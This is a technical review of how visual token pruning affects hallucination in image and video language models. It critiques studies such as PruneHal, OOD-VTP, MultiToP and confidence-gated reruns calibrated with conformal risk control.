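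As with the multiple-choice video tests, pruning does little damage when a model can answer without the visual input. On ScienceQA-IMG, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed within 1.4 points of its unpruned accuracy with every selector. It scores 63.8% with the image and 58.9% without it, so most of its accuracy does not depend on the image tokens that pruning removes.

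### Denials are not inventions

These results show that pruning causes errors, but most are false denials, not hallucinations. Descriptions test more directly whether pruning also makes the model invent objects, because the model can mention any object. Tan had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe the 500 POPE photographs in detail and compared the objects it mentioned with the labels. The share of mentions that are false is a standard measure called CHAIR. The last column gives the approximate number of false mentions, calculated by multiplying CHAIR by the total number of mentions.

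| Selector, 64 tokens | Object mentions | Real objects mentioned (%) | Mentions that are false (%) | False mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2,205 | 76.6 | 24.7 | 545 |
| CLS attention | 1,864 | 65.0 | 24.5 | 457 |
| VisionZip | 1,833 | 64.4 | 23.9 | 438 |
| FastV | 1,458 | 51.3 | 23.7 | 346 |
| Coverage | 2,139 | 72.3 | 26.7 | 571 |
| DivPrune | 2,194 | 74.3 | 26.7 | 586 |
| CDPruner | 2,304 | 76.1 | 28.5 | 657 |
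| Random | 1,946 | 65.0 | 27.6 | 537 |

With the attention-ranked selectors, about 24% of mentions are false, almost the same as without pruning. The model mentions fewer objects, so the number of false mentions falls, by more than a third with FastV. With the selectors that did best on POPE's yes/no questions, the model makes slightly more false mentions. It makes the most with CDPruner, which had the highest POPE accuracy.

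*AgilePruner* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Without pruning, 13.9% of the objects the model mentioned were not in the image, and it mentioned 78.7% of those that were. The figures were 13.5% and 69.3% with FasterVLM, which ranks tokens by attention, and 18.0% and 76.4% with DivPrune. These false-mention rates are all lower than Tan's, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

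Baek and colleagues then kept 64 tokens and gradually replaced DivPrune's choices with high-attention tokens. When three quarters of the tokens were chosen by attention, the share of false mentions fell from 18.0% to 14.1%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 76.4% to 70.5%. They conclude that attention-based selection suppresses hallucination. It does compared with DivPrune, but the attention-based FasterVLM hallucinates at practically the same rate as the unpruned model. A more accurate reading is that selecting for diversity makes the model mention more objects that aren't there, while selecting by attention mainly makes it miss more of the real ones.

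Neither study establishes why diverse tokens lead to more hallucinations. Diverse tokens may give the model isolated fragments of many things, enough to prompt a guess but not enough to identify the object. Baek and colleagues note that DivPrune's descriptions were broader and more speculative.

The wording of a question can lead a model to invent an answer about an object whose tokens were removed. Ma and colleagues asked for the name on a small café sign in a picture dominated by a camel. FastV discarded the sign's tokens, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "The Camel Cafe", although the sign reads "Daily Grind". The question assumed there was a name, so a denial was not an obvious answer. But the unpruned model also invented a name, "Caffe Vivo", which appears nowhere in the picture. Ma and colleagues chose the example to show their own method's advantages, and that method gave the right name.

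### From objects to events

The result most likely to hold for video is that a selector can remove the evidence for an answer without lowering the model's confidence in that answer, since nothing marks the gaps in a pruned video either. If a selector drops the phone from the kitchen clip, the model will probably make an omission error and deny that the man looked at his phone, just as the image model denied that there was a bus.

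It is much less clear what would happen with a question about an event that never took place. Tan's test works because the bus has tokens to remove and return. It can't show why a model might report a bus that isn't in the image, because there are no bus tokens to remove. The same is true of the egg-cracking in the kitchen clip, which no patch shows.

Losing evidence may also affect events and objects differently. Once the bus is deleted, little in the picture may suggest a bus. With an event, the remaining tokens may still suggest the false answer, as in the example of the person beside a bicycle, so the model is likely to err by answering "yes". This might help explain why LLaVA-Video with VisionZip seemed to answer "yes" too often on EventHallusion, whereas the image models answered "no" too often on POPE. No one has tested this explanation.

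Events also need evidence from more than one moment. A fifth of an object's area was usually enough to recognise it, but a single frame of a hand near a carton cannot show whether the eggs went in or came out. In *Keeping the Evidence Chain*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied pruning on a task that needs such evidence. The model must find when a described event starts and ends, and its score is the time shared by the predicted and true intervals, divided by the total time the two cover. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 56.7% on the Charades-STA benchmark with all tokens. When pruning kept 12.5% of the tokens, it averaged 14.5% with VisionZip, 35.3% with FastVID and 49.9% with SemVID, the paper's own method.

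They had no masks for events, so they used the model's attention to estimate how much evidence remained after pruning. Their measure compares the patches the model attends to for the question in the full video with those it attends to after pruning. It ranked the three methods in the same order as the scores did, but it is less direct than a mask because it relies on attention. The scores measure how well the model locates an event it has been told about, not whether it invents one.

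One of their experiments comes closer to an intervention. They kept FastVID but changed how many tokens each frame received, favouring frames that matched the described event or differed from the frame before. On Qwen3-VL-4B, this raised the score from 36.0% to 48.9% with the same total number of tokens. So it matters a good deal which frames the tokens come from, although, unlike Tan's test, this experiment did not target labelled evidence.

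A video version of Tan's test would need people to mark where and when the evidence for each answer appears. For the glance at the phone, researchers could restore the eight tokens that show it and compare the result with restoring eight others from the same two frames. For the eggs, they would have to restore the tokens that show what the man's hands did instead of cracking the eggs, then ask whether he cracked them and whether he set them down. If both answers became more accurate, the restored tokens would have supplied evidence. If the model just said "yes" more often to both questions, or "no" more often to both, the tokens would only have shifted its preference for one answer.

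## PruneHal and OOD-VTP: when removing tokens lowers hallucination scores

In the tests so far, pruning mostly made models miss things, and with some selectors it also made them invent slightly more. Several research groups report instead that models hallucinate less with fewer visual tokens. Two of these groups prune specifically to reduce hallucination and treat the saved computation as a bonus. Their evidence comes from image models, and some of the gains are too large to be chance.

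### The attention-dilution argument

*PruneHal* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that attention weights sum to one. Many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 visual tokens repeat similar content, such as patches of the same wall or sky. Each takes a little attention, and together they may leave too little for the few tokens that matter.

To test this, they had the model describe 500 photographs and examined the 223 captions that contained a false object. In shallow, middle and deep layers, the visual tokens received less attention when the model wrote the false words than on average over the caption. In a second test, they doubled the attention to the visual tokens just before a false word. For one photograph, this changed the incorrect word "bed" to the correct word "window".

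The first result is weaker than it looks, because attention to the image declines as a caption gets longer and invented details are more common towards the end. False words could therefore coincide with low attention merely because of where they occur. A fairer test would compare false object words with true ones at the same point in a caption. The doubling test avoids this problem, but Sun and colleagues show only a few examples of it.

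Pruning also does less to concentrate attention than the argument suggests. Suppose the visual tokens in a layer receive a total share V of the attention, and pruning removes tokens that received R. If nothing else changes, the weight of every remaining token grows by a factor of 1/(1 − R), and the visual share becomes

(V − R) / (1 − R)

With V = 0.20 and R = 0.05, each remaining weight grows by about 5%, but the visual share falls from 20% to 15.8%. The weights on the prompt and caption words grow by the same 5%, so a useful visual token gains no weight relative to the text, though it makes up a larger part of the visual information. Pruning should therefore help more if the removed tokens were misleading than if they were only redundant.

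Sun and colleagues also show that the average attention per visual token rises with heavier pruning, while hallucinations fall. Most of that rise comes from removing the least attended tokens from the average. In the example, keeping 40% of the tokens would nearly double the average for this reason alone.

### Pruning while the model writes

Unlike most pruning methods, PruneHal lets the model read the whole image and begin its answer before removing any visual tokens. Besides its key vector, each token has a value vector, which holds the content that attention passes on. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new word. PruneHal deletes the entries for some visual tokens from this cache, so later words can no longer attend to those tokens.

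Two settings control the process. The first, r, is the share of visual tokens to keep at each pruning, and the second, t, is the maximum number of prunings. At the first word, the software records the average attention per visual token in each layer. At the second word, it keeps only the most attended share r in each layer. It then prunes again whenever the average in at least half of the layers drops below √r times a reference level, which it resets after each pruning. For LLaVA-1.5, r is 0.4 and t is 3, so the 576 tokens can shrink to about 230, then 92, then 37. For Qwen-VL-7B, which predates the Qwen models discussed above, r is 0.9 and t is 4, so at least 66% of the tokens remain.

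The model always generates the first word from the full image, so PruneHal can't change a one-word answer. Sun and colleagues therefore leave out POPE and test PruneHal on descriptions instead.

### What CHAIR counts

The share of false mentions that Tan measured is one of two versions of CHAIR. Both compare the objects in a caption with human labels and reference captions:

CHAIR per mention = false object mentions / all object mentions

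CHAIR per caption = captions with at least one false object / all captions

Suppose a model describes a photograph of the kitchen and names ten objects, of which the last two, a kettle and a chair, are false. The per-mention rate is 20%, and the caption counts as hallucinated. Neither score measures completeness, so if the model stopped after the first five objects, both would be perfect even though the caption would leave out three real objects.

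CHAIR also ignores actions. A caption saying that the man cracks two eggs into the pan would get a perfect score whether or not he does, because the man, the eggs and the pan are all there.

The table shows the results Sun and colleagues report with greedy decoding, before and after PruneHal, in percent.

| Model | CHAIR per caption | CHAIR per mention |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 44.6 → 35.2 | 12.5 → 10.0 |
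| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.2 → 34.6 | 12.1 → 9.4 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 60.0 → 52.8 | 24.2 → 23.3 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | 53.6 → 52.4 | 14.7 → 13.5 |

PruneHal reduced the number of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a false object from 223 to 176 out of 500. That drop is significant even if as many captions as possible changed in either direction (z = 2.4), as is the drop for the 13B model. Qwen-VL improved by only six captions, which could be noise. PruneHal also improved on every decoding method Sun and colleagues combined it with. Adding it to DeCo, which uses information from earlier layers to correct the next word, lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B captions with a false object from 36.8% to 28.0%.

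The reduction in hallucination depended on which tokens were kept. When the least attended tokens were kept instead of the most attended, 17.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's mentions were false, compared with 12.5% without pruning.

### Did the captions get shorter?

Sun and colleagues do not report how long the captions are or what share of the real objects they mention. One of their examples shows why both measures matter. The original caption has about 90 words and describes a woman on a motorcycle, with a car and a handbag nearby. The PruneHal caption has about 60 words and mentions neither the car nor the handbag.

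The two CHAIR figures together give a rough idea of how much the captions shrank. If each mention had the same independent chance p of being false, a caption with n mentions would contain at least one false object with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If mentions were independent of each other, the published figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B would imply 4.4 mentions per caption without pruning and 4.1 with it. PruneHal would then have removed about a quarter of the false mentions but only about 4% of the true ones. Real mentions are not independent, so this estimate can't replace a count, but it suggests that shorter captions explain only a small part of the gain.

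The result on AMBER, another image benchmark, is less favourable. For the same model, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 30.6% to 26.7%, but the per-mention rate fell only from 6.5% to 6.2%. The same calculation gives 5.4 mentions per response without pruning and 4.9 with it, so much of the drop in the share of responses with a hallucination may come from the model mentioning less. AMBER also has a completeness score, called Cover, but Sun and colleagues did not report it.

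As an indirect check, GPT-4V rated LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions from 1 to 10 for correctness and detail, with instructions not to count invented details. With pruning, correctness rose from 6.04 to 6.98, while detail barely changed, from 6.76 to 6.73. This supports a real gain, though a general rating could miss the loss of one or two small objects.

### OOD-VTP: removing tokens far from the text

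*Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* offers a different reason to prune. The vectors from the vision encoder never match the language model's own representations perfectly. A badly matched visual token is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it differs from the input the language model learned to handle, and it may make the output unpredictable. The paper's method, OOD-VTP, removes the visual tokens farthest from the text. It defines the distance of visual token j as

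D_j = min_i (−a_ij) = −max_i a_ij

where a_ij is the attention that text token i gives to visual token j, averaged over the attention heads of one layer. Only the last half of the text tokens count, since they have had the most opportunity to absorb the question and the image. If three of these text tokens give a street sign weights of 0.001, 0.020 and 0.003, its distance is −0.020. A patch of wall with weights of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.001 has a distance of −0.002, which is larger, so the wall goes first. Strong attention from a single text token is enough to save a patch.

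In practice, the distance is an attention score with the sign reversed, so OOD-VTP resembles FastV applied at a different layer and using more of the text. The paper calls the distance a proxy and supports it with a check that doesn't use attention. At three middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the tokens marked for pruning had a lower cosine similarity to the average text vector than the other tokens did. The lower similarity could mean that these tokens confuse the model, or just that they are irrelevant to the question.

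The best layer and pruning ratio were found by searching on 30% of each benchmark, testing removal of 25%, 50% or 75% of the tokens at each of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 28 layers. The best setting for captions was removing 75% at layer 6. For HallusionBench, it was removing 25% at layer 18, though pruning anywhere from layer 14 to layer 21 clearly helped. The paper suggests that by the middle layers the text tokens already contain the useful information from the image.

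Choosing the best of 84 combinations exaggerates the gain on the data used for the search. Accuracy on HallusionBench rose by 2.89 points on that data but by only 0.75 points on the rest, or about five questions out of roughly 670. With layer 14 fixed for every benchmark, the gain was about two questions, and neither this gain nor the five-question one is distinguishable from chance.

The caption result is much stronger. The number of Qwen2.5-VL-7B captions containing a false object fell from 82 to 54 out of 350, a statistically significant drop regardless of which captions changed (z = 2.4). For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the number fell from 100 to 89, which could be due to chance.

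In a control experiment on HallusionBench, removing the most distant tokens improved accuracy, removing the nearest lowered it, and removing tokens at random gave a result in between. The shorter sequence alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. But this ranking doesn't confirm the out-of-distribution explanation either, because any good measure of relevance to the question would produce the same ranking.

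### A better CHAIR score from a model that sees less

The same paper tested four other compression methods. One of them, VTW, removes every visual token after a certain layer. Average pooling merges neighbouring tokens. All figures in the table are percentages. Lower is better for CHAIR, and higher is better for the other two tests.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: CHAIR per caption | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: HallusionBench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: POPE | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: CHAIR per caption | LLaVA-OneVision-7B: HallusionBench |
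|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 23.43 | 59.73 | 84.36 | 28.57 | 52.68 |
| FastV | 22.57 | 53.49 | 78.60 | 30.57 | 49.95 |
| PDrop | 16.86 | 56.46 | 80.14 | 28.57 | 48.26 |
| Average pooling | 20.29 | 59.14 | 82.17 | 29.43 | 50.37 |
| VTW | 14.57 | 43.54 | 65.39 | 36.29 | 36.07 |
| OOD-VTP | 15.43 | 60.48 | 85.03 | 25.43 | 51.74 |

HallusionBench has 1,129 yes-or-no questions about 346 images. Guessing scores about 50%. The paper used the 951 questions that come with an image.

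On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VTW has the best CHAIR score in the table, ahead of OOD-VTP, but by far the worst accuracy. It lowers the share of captions with a false object from 23.43% to 14.57%, but HallusionBench accuracy falls from 59.73% to 43.54%, which is worse than guessing. CHAIR most likely improves because the model mentions fewer objects when it has lost the image, so it has fewer chances to name a false one.

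On LLaVA-OneVision-7B, however, VTW raised the per-caption hallucination rate from 28.57% to 36.29%. The paper doesn't explain why the rate moved in opposite directions for the two models.

OOD-VTP avoids VTW's large losses, but the paper doesn't control for caption length or the share of real objects mentioned. The HallusionBench score can't make up for this, because it was measured with much lighter pruning, applied at a later layer, than the caption score. In Tan's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which did count real objects, pruned models often omitted them while the share of false mentions hardly changed.

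The paper's per-mention CHAIR scores don't help either. It reports 0.82% for the unpruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but also 82 captions that contain a false object, which means at least 82 false mentions. For those to be 0.82% of all object mentions, there would have to be about 10,000 mentions, or 29 per caption. The denominator was probably something larger than the number of object mentions, perhaps the number of words.

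### Gains on POPE, losses on HallusionBench

POPE penalises a model for denying that a real object is present, so a model can't improve its score by saying less. Some pruned models still score higher on it. This result changes with a harder test or a newer model.

*Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, a November 2025 benchmark study, covers ten pruning methods and three model families. In its tests, InternVL3-8B lost much more on HallusionBench than on POPE. With a third of the tokens left, the model's relative losses were 0.1% to 1.9% on POPE and 5.8% to 25.2% on HallusionBench, depending on the method. With a ninth left, they were 1.5% to 5.5% on POPE and 23.4% to 30.8% on HallusionBench. GPrune, which tries to keep representative tokens from both foreground and background, had the smallest HallusionBench loss with a third of the tokens left.

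The questions probably explain much of this difference. POPE's questions are about everyday objects, which a model can often recognise from a few patches. A HallusionBench question may depend on a small label or the exact length of a line. In an example from the OOD-VTP paper, the answer depended on the bar for Switzerland in a chart, and FastV kept many background tokens but few near the country's name.

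On LLaVA-1.5-7B, even randomly removing two thirds of the tokens raised the POPE score from 80.1 to 84.2. Random removal can't pick out harmful tokens, so part of the gain must have another cause. The baseline may be unusually low, since other papers report 85.9 for the same unpruned model. The scoring method may also contribute. VTW scored exactly 0 in one setting, which would be odd if the score were accuracy, because a model that always said "no" would be right half the time. It would fit an F1 score, which is 0 for a model that always says "no" and 67 for one that always says "yes". If the score is F1, a model could raise it by saying "yes" more often, without getting better at recognizing objects.

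Three other pruning methods show how much the result depends on the model. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* presents QViD, which finds the main patterns of similarity between the question's words and the visual tokens, then keeps the visual tokens that contribute most to them. *FlowCut* (Tong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines attention with two other measures of importance and prunes gradually inside the vision encoder. *Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents DART, which picks a few "pivot" tokens and keeps the tokens least similar to them. The table gives POPE scores for different shares of tokens kept.

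| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B: all | LLaVA-1.5-7B: a third | LLaVA-1.5-7B: a ninth | Qwen2-VL-7B: all | Qwen2-VL-7B: a third | Qwen2-VL-7B: a ninth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QViD | 85.9 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 88.2 | 85.6 | 78.4 |
| FlowCut | 85.9 | 86.1 | 80.2 | 87.2 | 86.0 | 81.8 |
| DART | 85.9 | 82.8 | 73.9 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 77.9 |

Scores improve only on the older model, and only when a third of its tokens are left. FlowCut gains a negligible 0.2 and QViD a more substantial 1.5. With one ninth of the tokens left, every score is lower than without pruning.

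QViD shows the same split on HallusionBench. With a third of the tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 47.9% to 48.6%, while Qwen2-VL-7B fell from 67.5% to 62.3%. LLaVA-1.5-7B was already no better than guessing, so pruning had little room to lower its accuracy. A weak model's stable score on this test is therefore little evidence of whether it needs the removed tokens.

DART's scores in the table come from pruning after the second layer of the language model. When Wen and colleagues pruned after layer 10, 15 or 20, the POPE score rose above that of the unpruned model, and they suggest that removing duplicate tokens may reduce hallucination. But at depths such as 15 and 20, removing every visual token lowered scores by only 0.1% to 1.6%. The model had apparently extracted most of what it needed from the image by then, so a small gain can't show that the remaining tokens helped it interpret the image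 better.

### When pruning is most likely to help

The best-supported gains come from removing the tokens that the text attends to least. FastV does this too, and its timing may explain why it does so much worse. It prunes after the second layer, before much information from the image has reached the question tokens. PruneHal prunes only after every layer has processed the full image. Baek and colleagues found almost no change in LLaVA-1.5-7B's false mentions when an attention-based selector pruned before the language model, whereas PruneHal cut them by a fifth. OOD-VTP's caption result is a partial exception to this explanation, since it came from pruning at layer 6.

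Removing tokens gradually, as PruneHal does, also seems to work better than removing many at once. Sun and colleagues tested PruneHal on LLaVA-1.5-7B against two versions of a single early pruning, one that kept 40% of the tokens and one that kept 6.4%, the lowest level PruneHal can reach.

| Pruning | CHAIR per caption (%) | CHAIR per mention (%) | Detail, out of 10 | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
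| None | 44.6 | 12.5 | 6.76 | 28.3 |
| Once, to 40% | 40.8 | 11.9 | 6.72 | 29.5 |
| Once, to 6.4% | 37.2 | 11.1 | 6.36 | 26.2 |
| PruneHal | 35.2 | 10.0 | 6.73 | 29.4 |

Cutting the tokens once, to 6.4%, reduced false objects but also reduced detail and general ability. PruneHal reduced false objects further without losing either. Sun and colleagues tuned its settings on the same 500 photographs, which may make the result look better than it is, but all six combinations of settings they tried on LLaVA-1.5-7B improved on the unpruned model.

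The effect of pruning also depends on how redundant the model's tokens are. Wen and colleagues note that DART does less well on models that put more information into each token, such as Qwen2-VL, which merges tokens during training. If newer models already remove much of the repetition themselves, pruning has less of it to remove and risks discarding more useful information.

None of these six studies tests whether pruning reduces invented events in video. DART, QViD and FlowCut include video tests, but only of ordinary question answering. Those tests also show some small gains. When QViD kept a quarter of the tokens, Video-LLaVA-7B's score rose from 36.2% to 37.7% on VideoMME but fell from 42.9% to 41.5% on MVBench.

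PruneHal's early cut could be a particular problem for brief events. With the LLaVA-1.5 settings, it would reduce the kitchen clip's 6,272 visual tokens to about 2,500 when the model had written only a word or so. The eight tokens that show the phone would have to receive high attention well before the caption reached that moment, and the model couldn't recover them if they were removed. It could still mention the phone if the prompt's tokens already contained information about it.

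The video tests discussed earlier show only faint signs of a benefit. HoliTom's slightly higher yes/no score on EventHallusion at 20% retention reflects one more correct answer, and FastVID's lower hallucination cost on ARGUS came with more omissions.

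## Patched tokens and budgets set by confidence: two attempts at repair

Tan's test corrected most of the wrong answers by restoring an object's tokens, but it needed labels showing where the object was. Two methods from 2026 are designed to correct errors without such labels. One replaces visual tokens that might mislead the model, and the other runs the model again with every token when its first answer looks uncertain.

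### Replacing tokens instead of removing them

*MultiToP* (Gao, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network, the patcher, in front of the language model. The patcher takes the visual tokens and the question as input and gives each visual token one score for keeping it and one for replacing it. If the replacement score is higher, the patcher replaces the token with a "patch token". All the replaced positions get the same patch token, which is the average of the clip's visual tokens plus a learned correction that depends on the video and the question.

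MultiToP therefore does not compress the input. If it replaced 20% of the kitchen clip's 6,272 tokens, the language model would still receive 6,272 vectors, about 1,254 of them identical. But like pruning, it discards the visual information in the replaced tokens.

The video model itself stays frozen. Gao, Xing and colleagues train only the patcher, on 3,000 examples with known answers, by minimising

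L = L_ce + λ_rank · L_rank + λ_sparse · L_sparse

The first term, L_ce, is low when the frozen model gives the correct answer a high probability after patching. L_sparse is the squared difference between the share of tokens replaced and a target, which is 20% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 30% for Video-LLaVA-7B.

L_rank steers the replacements towards frames that matter less to the answer. To estimate how much each frame matters, the training procedure runs the original model with the correct answer and measures how much attention the answer's words give to the 32 most attended tokens in each frame. If the answer is that the man looks at his phone, the two frames with the phone should score highest. L_rank then penalizes the patcher if it is more likely to replace tokens in those frames than in the others. After training, the patcher needs neither the correct answer nor the attention measurements.

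### Fewer inventions or fuller descriptions?

The tests use VideoHallucer's paired questions and two other benchmarks, Vript-HAL and VidHalluc. Vript-HAL scores a detailed description against a reference on precision, the share of the description that matches the reference, and recall, the share of the reference that the description covers. VidHalluc covers actions, scene changes and the order of events. The table shows scores in percent before and after patching.

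| Test | Video-LLaVA-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, both answers right | 16.39 → 24.08 | 47.69 → 57.58 |
| Vript-HAL, precision | 54.00 → 68.28 | 62.97 → 70.68 |
| Vript-HAL, recall | 25.45 → 26.62 | 27.00 → 48.21 |
| VidHalluc, yes/no | 23.88 → 25.08 | 58.57 → 74.64 |
| VidHalluc, multiple choice | 65.18 → 65.22 | 86.32 → 89.08 |
| VidHalluc, scene changes | 30.12 → 42.02 | 37.30 → 61.35 |
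| VidHalluc, order of events | 28.83 → 49.33 | 56.50 → 86.83 |

The main result is a 50.6% relative rise on Vript-HAL in Qwen3-VL-4B's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most of that rise comes from recall, so the descriptions mainly became more complete. The share of content that didn't match the reference also fell, from 37% to 29%. For Video-LLaVA, that share fell from 46% to 32% with almost no change in recall, which is better evidence of reduced hallucination.

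A shift towards one answer doesn't explain the gains on VideoHallucer. Patching reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's excess of "no" answers from 9 percentage points to 3. Video-LLaVA's improved score is still no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

The gains also vary with model size, which Gao, Xing and colleagues don't explain. On event ordering, the 4B model gained 30 points, but the 2B and 8B models gained less than 3. On yes/no questions, all three gained at least 11.

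It is less clear that the gains come from removing misleading tokens. The patch token is trained on correct answers and then fills a fifth of the visual positions, so it could improve the model's answers whichever tokens it replaces, as an extra instruction might. Training without L_rank still raised the VideoHallucer score to 56.35%, so choosing the right frames accounts for little of the gain. Video-LLaVA also improved from 40.90% to 48.50% on ActivityNet-QA, an ordinary question-answering test. Putting the trained patch token in random positions would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

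Patching adds little to running time and memory use. Qwen3-VL-4B took 38.2 milliseconds per generated token with the patcher and 37.9 without it, and memory use rose from 8.4 to 9.1 gigabytes. Temporal contrastive decoding took 87.8 milliseconds per token. These times come from long descriptions, but the patcher runs once per question, so it would add proportionally more time to a one-word answer.

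Gao, Xing and colleagues did not test MultiToP on compressed input or use EventHallusion. If a selector has already dropped the phone, the patcher can't bring it back, because it builds the patch token from the tokens that remain. Patching could also make things worse. A patcher trained on full sequences has learned to replace a fifth of the tokens in a mostly repetitive set, but good pruning leaves few repetitive tokens. At 10% retention, it would overwrite about 125 of the kitchen clip's 627 tokens, and some of those might be the only ones showing an event. But patching could also help, by overwriting attention sinks that the selector had kept. Only a test on pruned video could show which effect is larger.

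### A second answer when confidence is low

Pruning will lose evidence, and the other repair is meant to detect when it has. In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, the model first answers with 11% of the visual tokens, which is 64 of 576 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. If its confidence reaches a threshold τ, the system returns that answer. Otherwise the model answers again with all the tokens, and the system returns the second answer.

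A high threshold is safe but saves little. Tan and colleagues set it with conformal risk control, a method from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for keeping the average loss on new cases below a chosen limit. They take n calibration images and run every question about them both ways. For each possible threshold, L_j(τ) is the share of questions about image j on which the system's final answer would differ from the unpruned model's. The rule picks the lowest τ for which

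(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable average. The added 1 stands for the next image and assumes the worst, that every answer about it will differ.

With 250 calibration images and ε = 2%, the losses can total at most 0.02 × 251 − 1 = 4.02, an average of 1.6% per image. POPE has 18 questions per image, so this allows 72 of the 4,500 answers to differ. With fewer than 49 images, the added 1 would exceed the limit by itself, and the system would have to use all the tokens for every question.

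The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that any of them could equally well have been the new one. It therefore doesn't cover X-rays if the threshold was set on everyday photographs. The loss must also never increase as the threshold rises, and some threshold must bring it within the limit. The last two conditions hold here because a higher threshold only sends more questions to the unpruned model, and a high enough one sends them all.

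### Agreement with the unpruned model, not truth

The rule can be calibrated without correct answers, but this means that the guarantee covers only agreement with the unpruned model. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 13% of POPE questions wrong with all its tokens, and the system can repeat all of these errors without using any of the 2% allowed for deviations. If the pruned model corrects one of them, that counts as a deviation. The limit does ensure that accuracy falls by no more than 2 points on average, since the system can lose a correct answer only where its answer differs from the unpruned model's.

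The guarantee also holds only on average over images and questions. If one question in twenty concerns a small object, the system could change 40% of the answers to those questions and no others, and the overall deviation would be only 2%. The remaining deviations are also cases where the pruned model was confident, so its confidence can't be used to flag them as doubtful.

### Where the saving comes from

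Suppose there are 100 POPE questions, each with 61 tokens of text. Without pruning, LLaVA-1.5-7B processes 100 × (576 + 61) = 63,700 input tokens. A first pass with 64 visual tokens per question processes 100 × (64 + 61) = 12,500, about a fifth as many.

With coverage selection, the pruned model disagrees with the unpruned one on about 7 of the 100 questions, and the system has to catch 5 or 6 of these to stay within the limit. These answers tend to have low confidence, so rerunning the 17 least confident answers is enough. The reruns take 17 × 637 = 10,829 tokens, which brings the total to 23,329. That is 37% of the tokens the unpruned model uses, close to the 36% that Tan and colleagues report.

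The next table compares this with other ways of choosing what to rerun. The number of reruns is estimated from the reported compute. A random score is unrelated to which answers will differ, while a perfect score identifies exactly those answers.

| Selector | What decides the reruns | Answers that differ, per 100 | Reruns, per 100 | Cost (unpruned = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Perfect score | 7 | 7 | 0.26 |
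| Coverage | Model's confidence | 7 | 17 | 0.36 |
| Coverage | Random score | 7 | 77 | 0.97 |
| FastV | Perfect score | 21 | 21 | 0.46 |
| FastV | Model's confidence | 21 | 80 | 1.05 |

Pruning alone would therefore save almost nothing under this guarantee. The saving depends on confidence being lower where the pruned model's output differs from the unpruned model's.

FastV changes three times as many answers, and many of these are confident denials of objects whose tokens are gone. A confidence threshold high enough to catch those errors also catches most of the correct answers. The system then runs both passes on about 80 questions in 100, which takes more compute than never pruning. Tan and colleagues also trained a small model to predict disagreement from the confidence and from whether the answer was "yes" or "no". On a slightly different split of the data, this lowered FastV's compute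 from 1.08 to 0.91 times that of never pruning, only a small saving.

Pruning saves less compute on GQA, where questions are open-ended. It changes more of the answers, 19% with coverage selection, and compute at the same 2% limit rises to 0.80 with coverage selection and 1.08 with FastV. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives similar results with coverage selection, 0.41 on POPE and 0.77 on GQA. The 32B version saves less, at 0.52 and 0.87.

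The time saved also depends on how many questions the system handles at once. In batches of 32, the two-stage system answered all 9,000 POPE questions in 207 seconds instead of 477. For single questions, a first pass with coverage selection took 62 milliseconds, longer than the unpruned model's 53, partly because the implementation runs the vision encoder twice.

### What a video version would need

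Nobody has tested this guarantee on video. It requires, at minimum, a confidence score that falls when a video model loses the evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with only 6. The model's median reported confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it lacks evidence.

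The results are less discouraging than that. Confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. When the system withheld answers with a confidence below 0.71, it answered 53.7% of questions instead of 63.7%, but the error rate among those it answered stayed at about 9%. This threshold would have stopped Ortiz's example of overconfidence, a wrong answer about two dogs with a confidence of 0.70. A test that showed the model only the first half of each video gives a better reason for concern. Accuracy fell by 5 points compared with the 18-frame version, while the average probability of the chosen answer fell by only 1.

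Some video systems already use confidence to decide whether to look again. In *CADER* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B answers from frames spread over a long video, and the system accepts the answer if its probability exceeds that of the next option by at least 0.97. Otherwise, the system searches for a relevant segment and samples it more densely. It accepted 38.6% of first answers, and accuracy on LVBench rose from 46.9% to 50.1%. Searching on every question gave 49.8%, so the confidence check avoided some searches without lowering accuracy. The system in *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) can accept its first answer, review the same frames or retrieve more. Both systems were designed for multiple-choice questions, and CADER's threshold is a fixed number with no guarantee.

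Deviation from the full model is easy to measure when the answer is a single word or letter. *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames* (2026) measures it for video on 192 questions about 64 videos. Removing all visual tokens two thirds of the way through the language model changed the first answer token for 0.5% of the questions on Qwen3-VL and 2.1% on Qwen2.5-VL. The paper uses these measurements to choose a single layer for all questions, not to decide which questions need more tokens. Conformal calibration would also need more videos. With only 64, the average measured deviation would have to be below 0.5% to meet a 2% limit.

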